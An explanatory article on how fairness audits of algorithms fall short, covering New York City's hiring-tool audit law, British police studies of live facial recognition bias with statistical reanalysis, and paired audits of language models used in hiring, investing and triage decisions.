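In 2021, New York City passed the first law aimed directly at hiring algorithms, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The Northeastern audit left out the combinations. The summary also gives the number of people whose group is unknown.

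The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use that figure in a lawsuit under another law. So a vendor that says its tool "passed" a Local Law 144 audit can only mean that an audit took place or that the ratios met some other standard.

The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. In the city's example, a vendor gives an auditor data "collected from multiple employers", and Bommasani and colleagues note that the calculation appears to merge all of it. For the main racial groups in the pymetrics data, that method would give ratios of 1.00 for White applicants, 0.97 for Hispanic, 0.91 for Asian and 0.90 for Black, which would not reveal the 82 positions.

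Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and report the group's size and selection rate. For a position with 2,404 applicants, they could leave out a group of 48. The rule is sensible because rates for small groups vary widely by chance, but readers have to notice a low rate themselves.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found posted audits for 18. The law requires audits only for tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit may therefore use no such tool, have decided that its tool doesn't count, or be ignoring the law.

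Enforcement has had the same weakness as a poor fairness check. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because rejected applicants rarely know which tool screened them or what the employer should have published.

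### What "passed its audit" tells an employer

Dunham describes employers who ask a vendor whether its tool has been audited, receive a report that it passed, and move on. Bana told HR Dive that buyers tend to accept such a finding without questioning it. She herself had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

An employer that read the Northeastern report in 2020 could reasonably conclude that the company's standard process tested models as advertised, and that a dishonest client would struggle to get around the test. That is useful to know, because a vendor without such a process might release much worse models. But an employer couldn't use the pass to judge whether its own model was one of the good ones, because if the company followed its process, the models behind the 82 positions had passed the same test as the others.

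The 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining risk. The average employer in the data had about 11 positions. If each position had an independent 10.6% chance of adverse impact against Black applicants, the chance that at least one was affected would be about 71%. The real figure is probably lower, because affected positions may cluster at certain employers, but an employer with that many positions shouldn't assume that none is affected.

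An employer can check its own positions by asking the vendor for the number of applicants and the selection rate in each group, separately for each job. The arithmetic takes minutes, although a job with few applicants may need several rounds of hiring before the result is meaningful. Employers have a strong reason to ask, since Bana says that they, rather than the vendor, bear the legal risk. A judge has ruled that Workday, another vendor, can also count as an employer under federal discrimination law, so applicants may be able to sue the vendor as well as the employer. Vendors have less reason to volunteer the figures. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that thorough fairness work costs money and takes skilled staff away from building products.

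Selection rates still don't show whether the people a model rejects could have done the job. Bana recommends that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the model recommends, and see how they fare. An employer that did this for 100 of its 2,404 applicants would have to consider about 42 people the software would normally have rejected.

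## Police facial recognition and the claim of no significant bias

The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that a British police force using facial recognition must investigate bias itself, rather than leave the testing to the vendor as employers who bought pymetrics's software could. The Metropolitan Police in London and Essex Police have since had their systems tested, and both have said publicly that the results showed no significant bias. The tests are good evidence that false matches are rare, but much weaker evidence that they are equally rare across demographic groups.

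Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity score between a face and a picture on the list is above a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who may stop the person. A false match can lead the police to stop someone they aren't looking for. Studies in the 2010s found that some face software performed worst on women and Black people, which raises the concern that most of these mistaken stops involve them.

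### The duty to check

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest. He lost in the High Court in 2019, partly because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies might discriminate, and the judges held that a force can't meet it by pointing to a lack of evidence of bias. South Wales Police had never tried to verify, directly or through an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court ruled that the force had not done enough to check for bias, but did not find that the software was biased.

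The force had offered some figures on the sex and ethnicity of people who triggered alerts. But it deleted everyone else's facial data almost immediately, so it didn't know how many people from each group had walked past, and nobody can calculate a group's false alert rate without that number.

### How the laboratory tested the Met's system

The Met and South Wales Police then commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Mansfield (2023) describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly from acting agencies, and had them walk past the cameras a total of about 4,000 times during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff later replayed the video through the forces' software, made by NEC. For the watchlist they used about 178,000 "filler" faces from police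 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people. The test subjects weren't on that list, so any match between a subject and a filler face was false.

The very large watchlist was sensible because the Met's own lists had fewer than 10,000 faces, and a list of that size would have produced almost no false matches to study. Mansfield divides the false match rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. At the software's default threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of people who were on the list, and with a list of 10,000 it would falsely match about one passer-by in 6,000.

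The weak point is the definition of fairness. Mansfield counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is zero, not statistically significant, or of no practical importance. A weaker test makes the second condition easier to meet. A laboratory that recruited 40 people instead of 405 would have found fewer significant differences, so the same software would have been more likely to count as equitable.

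This is how many people in each group the system falsely matched at least once:

| Threshold | Asian (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60, original settings | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, adjusted settings | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The adjusted settings let the software consider poorer images of faces, which raised the share of people it recognised.

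### No false matches at 0.64

At 0.64, the threshold the Met now uses, the system made no false matches. Mansfield concludes in his summary that the rate at this threshold "is identically 0.0 for all demographic groups." His results table more cautiously lists the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 as "< 0.004 %", which is an upper limit.

The rule of three gives the same limit. If the walks were independent, no false matches in 4,000 would put the rate below 3/4,000, or 0.075%, and dividing by 17.8 would give 0.004%, or about one in 24,000. But the walks weren't independent, because each subject went past about ten times with the same face, and people who resemble somebody on the list tend to keep matching. In the worst case, all of a person's walks have the same result, and the sample amounts to 405 independent observations instead of 4,000.

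The limits are even looser for each group. If the 111 Black subjects count as 111 trials, up to 2.7% of Black people could be prone to a false match against the filler list. With a list of 10,000, the limit falls to about one in 660. National police guidance suggests that the false match rate should be below one in 1,000, so on this pessimistic reading the test couldn't show that the system met the guidance for Black passers-by. The true rate is probably far lower, but showing that requires other evidence.

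One piece of evidence in the same study contradicts the "identically 0.0" figure. The laboratory also used the same matching software to compare still photographs of the subjects with the filler faces. A photograph of one Black woman in her twenties scored above 0.64 against someone else's picture. Mansfield used the scores from these comparisons to estimate false match rates for a typical London watchlist. At 0.64, the estimate is zero for five groups and about 3 in 100,000 for Black women, which is a very small risk and rests on one person.

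### Seven people at 0.60

At 0.60 with the adjusted settings, the system falsely matched seven people. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was White, although White people were the largest group. Mansfield reports that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The study doesn't show that calculation, but it is easy to try one. Suppose the system had picked seven people at random from the 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 White subjects. The chance that none of them would be White is

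(209/379) × (208/378) × … × (203/373) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. By the usual 5% standard, that is significant.

However, calculating the chance of an empty column after noticing that it is empty means choosing the question to fit the data. A fairer method treats the three groups alike and adds up the chances of every split at least as improbable as four, three and none, which gives about 1.7%. With the original settings, the split was two, four and none, and the same method gives about 2.7%. Neither result is conclusive, because the laboratory also compared sexes and ages at several thresholds, and an occasional fluke is expected among that many comparisons.

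It is unclear why the laboratory reached a different answer. Mansfield names the test (Welch's t-test, which compares two averages) and gives p-values for correct identifications, but does neither for false matches at 0.60. In its later study of the Essex system, the laboratory compared average false match rates per person. If it did the same here, a few people with several false matches each would have made the averages noisy and a real difference harder to detect.

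All seven people were between 21 and 30, an age group that made up about a quarter of the walks. The chance that seven people picked at random would all be in the same age group, out of the four used, is about one in 4,000. Mansfield's summary still describes false matches as equitable by age at thresholds of 0.60 and above.

At a lower threshold of 0.56, the system falsely matched 20% of the Black subjects and less than 2% of the White subjects, an imbalance that Mansfield reports was significant (p < 0.01). Raising the threshold discards the lower-scoring matches but doesn't change how the software scores faces. The imbalance could conceivably disappear among the highest scores, but nothing in the table suggests that it does, and Mansfield expects any increase in false alerts to fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

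The best defence of the system is Mansfield's third condition, that the difference is too small to matter. For a typical London watchlist at a match threshold of 0.60, the estimated false match rate is about one in 4,300 for Black men, 4,600 for Asian men and 4,700 for Black women, and below one in 10,000 for everyone else. If 4,000 Black people walk past the cameras in a day, the police should expect roughly one false alert among them. Reasonable people could find this acceptable, especially if an officer checks each alert before stopping anyone, but they would be accepting a small disparity rather than concluding that none exists.

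### What the Met told the public

The police's short account of the study leaves out nearly all of this. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that there are settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". It doesn't mention that the finding for false matches at the default setting depended on seven people, or that the imbalance was significant at lower settings.

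In August 2025, before the Notting Hill Carnival, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, went further, writing to campaign groups that the algorithm does not perform in a way that exhibits bias. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who led an independent review of the Met's early trials, objected that the laboratory's study didn't support the claim, because it had produced too few false matches to rule out bias. The Met stood by the study, replying that it uses the stricter threshold of 0.64 and that false alerts in real deployments are extremely rare.

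The Met was right that false alerts are rare. Its annual report for the year to September 2025 records ten among about 3.1 million faces, roughly one in 310,000. This count is much stronger evidence than 4,000 walks by 405 people, although it can include only errors that officers recognised.

Eight of those ten false alerts, however, involved Black people. How surprising that is depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past, which the Met doesn't record. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, but the share is higher in some of the places where the cameras operate. Even if 40% of passers-by had been Black, and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten would have involved Black people only about 1% of the time. At 50%, the chance would be about 5%.

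The watchlist could explain part of the imbalance. People are more likely to be mistaken for someone of their own ethnicity, so a list with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software handles every group equally well. The software would not be at fault in that case, but this would make little difference to the people stopped. Where the police use the cameras also matters, and no test of the software covers that decision. Garbett (2026), a London Assembly member and critic of live facial recognition, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met uses the technology disproportionately against Black people.

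### Essex before its own tests

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024 with software from a different company, Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed the force had promised to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false matches even across groups. That number came from the laboratory's test of the Met's NEC software, which Essex initially relied on. A score of 0.6 from one company's algorithm has no particular meaning in another's, so the test result did not apply to Corsight's software.

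The force also relied on figures from its supplier, Corsight. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, gives false match rates from an American test as 5 in 10,000 for White women and 11 in 10,000 for Black women. Jennings, the Essex officer who authorises the deployments, presents the difference of 6 in 10,000 as evidence that the software performs evenly, but the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for White women. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the American standards institute that supposedly ran the test held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited.

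To its credit, Essex then commissioned two independent studies of its actual system.

### Two studies of the Corsight system

For the first study, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. At the force's threshold of 55 out of 100, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people it should have. It recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. According to Jennings, it correctly identified about ten more Black people than White people for every 100 of each who walked past.

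This disparity differs from a false match because it affects people the police are looking for. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. (He is a criminologist, not the statistician who wrote with Altman about absence of evidence.) If Black and White suspects are equally likely to walk past, the police will arrest a larger share of the Black suspects, even if every person on the list is there for a reason.

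The second study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), replayed the 2022 video through the Corsight software, with 401 of the original subjects and a watchlist of about 180,000. At threshold 55, the system recognised 89% of people on the list. The rates were 90.8% for Black subjects and 87.6% for White subjects, and the difference was not significant.

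Low detection power doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The laboratory's 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and White subjects runs from −1 to 7 percentage points, below the ten points Cambridge found. But the test conditions were very different. The laboratory photographed its subjects for the watchlist on the same day they walked past the cameras, and it used recordings from London and Cardiff, while Cambridge tested the live system in Essex. A system that recognises nearly everyone also leaves less room for a gap. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) show that the committee sensibly advised Essex Police to consider both studies and ask the two teams to work out together why they differ. Neither the force nor either team appears to have published an explanation.

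The laboratory may also have missed a difference by comparing all six groups, defined by ethnicity and sex, in a single test, which was not significant (p = 0.15). The system recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of White men. Comparing those two groups directly, with the laboratory's standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002. These were the highest and lowest rates of the six, so that p-value overstates the evidence. But it stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by 15, the number of possible pairs, to correct for this. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on which reasonable test is used.

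### False matches in Essex

Both studies also looked for false matches, which matter more to the general public. In the laboratory's test, the system falsely matched an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman at threshold 55. They set off seven false alerts between them, five of which were for the woman, judging by the percentages in the laboratory's table. The laboratory writes that the number of alerts "is too low to reveal demographic variation" at this threshold.

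That is a frank description of a test with little power to detect bias. A test that counts people would have been significant only if all three had been Black or all three had been Asian. If Black people were ten times as likely as everyone else to get a false match, all three would have been Black only about 53% of the time, so the test would have missed even that disparity nearly half the time.

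The imbalance was significant at thresholds of 50 and below, where there were more false alerts to count. At 50, the false match rate against the full list was 1.71% for Black subjects, 0.20% for Asian subjects and zero for White subjects.

But the laboratory concludes that at a threshold of 55 "the algorithm is considered equitable" because the variation was not statistically significant. The warning about the number of alerts is three pages earlier. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, omits the warning. It mentions that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but gives only the reassuring results for 63 and 55.

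Four of the six false matches in the Cambridge study involved Black participants. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that, since Black people made up 23.8% of the observations, the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If the matches were independent and race had no effect, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 3% of the time. But each actor walked past about 12 times, so the matches may not have been independent, and the researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

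Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, its public summary of the two studies, states that neither found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals", and that the findings don't support this central national concern. The word "excessively" is fair, because both studies found few false matches, but "disproportionately" is hard to defend. Cambridge had reported suggestive evidence of disproportionate false matches. The laboratory had found a significant imbalance at lower thresholds and too few alerts to judge at the threshold the force uses.

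Jennings reports Cambridge's finding more bluntly, as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification." Jennings's assessment dates from February 2026, and the published Cambridge report is a sixth version from March, so Jennings may have been working from an earlier draft. The force's public summary, however, discusses both finished studies.

### Numbers on the force's web page

Some of the mistakes on Essex Police's website make the system look worse than it is. The website gives the chance of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The laboratory's figure was 0.002%. The page also reports four false alerts among "more than 108,000 faces", while Jennings gives the total number of faces as 2,586,230. If Jennings is right, the real rate was about one false alert per 650,000 faces.

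The page attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images. Jennings's case notes support this for two of them, where the watchlist image was a thumbnail or a tiny file. Jennings describes the third image as "of reasonable quality", and the match scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The fourth image was a large file showing a missing child in profile, and the system matched it to the wrong person with a score of 75.46. In the laboratory's test, no false alert had scored above 61. The laboratory considers the algorithm equitable at that threshold and above, partly because there were no false matches to compare. The 75.46 match, which happened in street use, shows that a higher threshold doesn't guarantee zero false alerts.

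Essex resumed deployments in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The force's page lists 16 deployments in which the cameras scanned about 281,000 faces and gave no incorrect alerts. By the rule of three, the false alert rate in those conditions is probably below one in 94,000. That is reassuring about the overall rate, but there are no false alerts to compare between groups, and the page doesn't break down the faces by ethnicity.

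Changing the threshold in response to the two studies would involve a trade-off. Cambridge suggested that the force could safely lower it, which would identify more wanted people of every group. In the laboratory's results, however, the imbalance in false matches becomes significant once the threshold drops to 50. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 except in exceptional cases. He also thought the small gain in identifications at 51 might not justify the extra false alarms, and Essex kept its threshold at 55.

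### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "the same"

Two of the laboratory's results show how little a non-significant finding can mean. At threshold 40, the system recognised 97.4% of Black subjects and 94.2% of White subjects, and the laboratory reported the variation by ethnicity as significant (p = 0.043). At threshold 55, the figures were 90.8% and 87.6%, and the variation was not significant (p = 0.23). The gap between Black and White subjects was 3.2 percentage points both times. The p-values differed mainly because individual recognition rates varied more at the higher threshold, which made the averages less certain.

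A significance test assumes there is no difference, and weak data are not enough to reject that assumption. When the laboratory counts a non-significant difference as equitable, it makes the same mistake as the investigators in the bleeding-veins trial that Altman and Bland described.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. It works like this:

1. Before seeing the data, somebody decides how large a difference would matter. This is the margin.
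2. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, in one direction or the other.
3. The groups count as equivalent only if the data are strong enough to reject both possibilities, each at the 5% level.

The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the two one-sided tests each leave out 5%, one at each end.

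For the Corsight system at threshold 55, the gap between Black and White subjects was 3.2 points. The standard error of each group's rate was 1.5 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1. The 90% interval is 3.2 ± 1.65 × 2.1, or from about −0.3 to 6.7 points. The system would pass if the police had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to 10 points, but it would fail with a margin of 5 because the interval extends past 5. The usual significance test doesn't use a margin, so the result is "not significant" in both cases.

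Mansfield's study of the Met's system has a starker example. It recognised 83% of Black women on the watchlist and 90% of everyone else, with a p-value of 0.051, and the summary describes correct identifications as equitable by ethnicity and sex. The 90% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 13 points. The system would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points or even 10. (Black women were the outlier among six groups, which makes the observed gap likely to exaggerate the real one. That is a reason to test more people, not to declare the groups equal.)

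A small study is less likely to pass an equivalence test, because fewer subjects mean a wider confidence interval. A police force that wanted to show its system was fair would therefore have a reason to pay for a larger test. It would also have to say publicly how much inequality it would accept, which may be one reason the method isn't more popular.

False matches are the hardest case because they are so rare. The police could set the margin as an absolute difference, such as one extra false alert per 10,000 passers-by, but a system with very few false alerts can pass that test even if nearly all of them involve one group. The laboratory's 2026 criteria similarly tolerate a significant imbalance if the worst-affected group has fewer than one false match per 1,000 people. At threshold 50, the false match rate for Black women would fail that standard with a watchlist of 18,000 but meet it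 with one of 1,800, close to the size Essex uses.

The margin could instead be a ratio, so that no group's false match rate may be more than double another's. This is closer to what most people mean by unbiased, but it requires far more data. Even if two groups had equal observed rates, each would need about a dozen falsely matched people before the 90% interval excluded a twofold difference. In the Met study, the system falsely matched only three White people at the lowest threshold tested, and none at thresholds of 0.58 or above.

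## Language models whose fairness results do not carry over to new settings

A police force can keep using the facial recognition software it tested until it decides to replace it. An employer that screens résumés with a large language model often can't, because the model runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which can change or withdraw it. The employer also writes the instructions, or prompt, and different wording can lead to different decisions. So an audit covers one model on one date with one prompt. (The model makes the decision itself here, whereas in Liu and Gao's experiments it read another program's notes.)

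### Changing only the name

The usual audit sends a model the same case several times, changing only a name or demographic word, and compares the answers. Researchers had long used matched fictitious applications to test employers this way. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024) proposed the method for language models when regulators were calling for audits but giving little guidance on how to do them.

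Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on pairs of job candidates. They created four pairs for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

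Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so its race gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had a race gap of 0.14 points and a gender gap of 0.11, neither significant. With so many pairs, its true race gap for this prompt is unlikely to be much more than half a point.

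That is a strong negative result, but it concerns an average. Every model released since 2024 gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Under a strict definition of individual fairness, each of those pairs is a counterexample, but the differences cancel out in the average when they favor each side equally often. Some of the differences may be random, since hosted models don't always repeat an answer exactly.

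### The same model name a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated the same paired audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model received a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles covered 216 combinations of founder gender, origin and university, and each model received each combination 25 times.

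A year later, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name and through the same service. This was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is supposed to stay fixed. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before.

Facchini reports the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities with a d of 0.47 in 2025, or about €17,000 per founder, and 0.37 in 2026, or about €13,000. The advantage of French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalty for a Chinese university fell from 0.24 to 0.10.

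Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly (p = 0.005). But the study used only 36 founder names, and once the analysis accounted for that, no individual change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For five of the nine effects, including those for elite education and gender, Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.2. So the pattern probably changed, but it's unclear which parts did. A repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same results as in September 2026, which makes random variation a less likely explanation, though one repeat is limited evidence. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered.

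Facchini also compared the 2025 models with the successors their providers offered a year later:

| Provider | Elite advantage (d), 2025 model | Successor, September 2026 | In euros, 2025 model | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.34 | 16,950 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

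For OpenAI and Mistral, the gap in euros and d moved in opposite directions. The amounts that Mistral's successor model gave founders varied much less, so a smaller gap in euros produced a larger d. An auditor could truthfully call the result better or worse, depending on the measure.

With DeepSeek's successor, the elite advantage also shifted toward the decision of whether to fund a founder at all. Among funded founders, the elite gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of being funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by two-thirds.

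Some of the 2025 findings did last. The elite advantage was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October 2026 Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches, and the advantage was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini concludes that language models as a class have this bias, but that any estimate of its size applies only to one model on one date. The results on race in hiring fit that pattern less well. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points a year later, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. None of the 13 newer models Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured White candidates, although the comparison included only one model from 2023.

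### How much warning providers give

New York City's hiring law lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year. None of the companies whose documents Facchini examined promises to keep a model available for a year after announcing its retirement.

| Company | Minimum notice it states for standard models | Notice it gave for an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
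| Google | none | 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | model still available |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks | a removal date only |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason for halving the notice period. The companies publish these periods in online documentation, which they can edit, and none of their standard contracts guarantees a stable model. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

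A model can also change while its name stays in use. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an otherwise unchanged model. An employer that only reads the model's answers would not notice either change.

### Teams of models

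Developers increasingly combine several models into a team, partly in the hope that discussion will cancel out individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also cancels out bias. They took 120 real emergency department cases and changed one word, so that "a 47-year-old Black male" became "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a model each rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies revised their ratings twice after seeing some of the others' answers, and a final call to the model combined the ratings. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers.

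In all 20 combinations, the team rated the Black version of the patient as more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels. In one typical combination, the team rated the Black version as more urgent in 23 of 360 comparisons and the White version as more urgent in 6.

A paired audit of the single models would have revealed this. Working alone, the models changed their urgency rating in 6 to 11% of comparisons, and most of those changes rated the Black version as more urgent. Weaker checks would have missed it, because the models were about equally accurate for both versions and anyone who read only one version's record would have seen a reasonable decision. The paper's statement that audits of single models can never certify a team's decision is therefore fair as a warning, but its race results are not an example of a bias that such an audit missed.

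The paper's evidence for a hidden sex bias is thin. One model showed no sex difference when working alone. In one team arrangement, the first round of discussion changed the difference in scan recommendations between the male and female versions of ten cases, each time in favour of men, but the team's final decisions showed no sex difference.

Wang and colleagues also stress that every model had at least one arrangement with a gap at least as large as the one in its members' first answers. Averaged over all 20 combinations, though, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. These figures also vary a lot by chance. The gap in the first answers from Mistral's model ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements, even though no copy had yet seen another's answer. The experiment does show that discussion failed to remove the bias.

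Telling the final step to ignore race, or deleting race from its input, barely changed the gap, because the members' ratings already reflected it. Asking every member to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of 20 combinations. Removing the word stating race from every input necessarily worked and barely reduced accuracy, but real records may reveal race in other ways.

Teams of different models are harder to predict. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had teams of three models predict people's income or credit risk. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between men and women. The typical team was slightly less biased than its members, but in rare cases the gap more than doubled. One team had a gap of over 13 percentage points, although none of its members exceeded 11.5. The income test included only 488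 people, so some of these changes may be due to chance. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports larger effects on tests of stereotyping, where communication between models more than tripled the bias in some cases.

### Company details in a hiring prompt

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all measurable bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this with short, generic prompts. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a company name, a location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page, while keeping the résumés and anti-bias instructions the same.

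With the generic prompt, the four openly available models in the main comparison had race gaps below about 2 percentage points. With the details, all four favoured Black candidates, and the gap for Mistral's model reached 11 points. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap vanished, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Women were also favoured over men, usually by less. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

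Part of the explanation may be that the four open models accepted nearly everyone when given the generic prompts, so they couldn't treat many people differently. They accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with those prompts, compared with 40% to 83% with the realistic details. The Alloy check of three applicants had a similar limitation, because it never reached a rejection.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that the model's reasoning never mentioned either. Wang and colleagues similarly found no mention of race in 1,983 explanations for the differing triage decisions. Reviewing a model's stated reasons therefore does not check for this kind of bias.

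As a remedy, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for text about Black and White people, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction u associated with race. During screening, they changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. This puts every candidate at the same point along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They did the same for gender.

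The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, suggested the candidate's race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. But the edit also changed overall acceptance rates. One model's rate rose from 54% to 67%. Closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would add only about 6 points to the average, so correcting the gap can't explain the whole increase. Employers also can't make this edit to a model they can access only through a provider's service.

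Later work gives more support for the direction of the bias than for the effect of context. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused the résumés on seven models and found advantages of about 3 to 5 points for Black and female candidates. They didn't compare simple prompts with realistic ones, so the central result of Karvonen and Marks still lacks a direct replication. Changing the context also doesn't always change the result. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit of 11 models in which small advantages for women and minorities persisted when the researchers changed the school district in the prompt from diverse to predominantly White.

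Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in three of these studies. Gao and colleagues found a race gap of 0.4 points and no gender gap. Arcuschin and colleagues found an advantage of 2.9 points for women in one of their gender tests, and Karvonen and Marks found a race gap of at least 6 points with Meta's text in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks used a preview version of the model, so the prompt may not be the only cause of the larger gap. An employer that had read only the study by Gao and colleagues could reasonably have called the model nearly unbiased.

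### When a shift is a harm

All these audits test whether a detail changes the output. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic change a bias and leave open whether it is unfair. One model they tested preferred candidates who spoke better Spanish, which is reasonable only for jobs where Spanish is relevant. Facchini likewise doesn't claim that favouring elite universities is unfair, and chose that effect partly because it was large enough to track over time.

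Hiring is the clearest case, because a candidate who loses an interview over a name has been treated unequally, whichever group benefits. Triage is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that unjustified urgency diverts scarce care and leads to unnecessary tests, but their models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. In four of the five models, the ratings for the Black version of the patient were slightly closer to the hospital's, so the White version may have been worse off.

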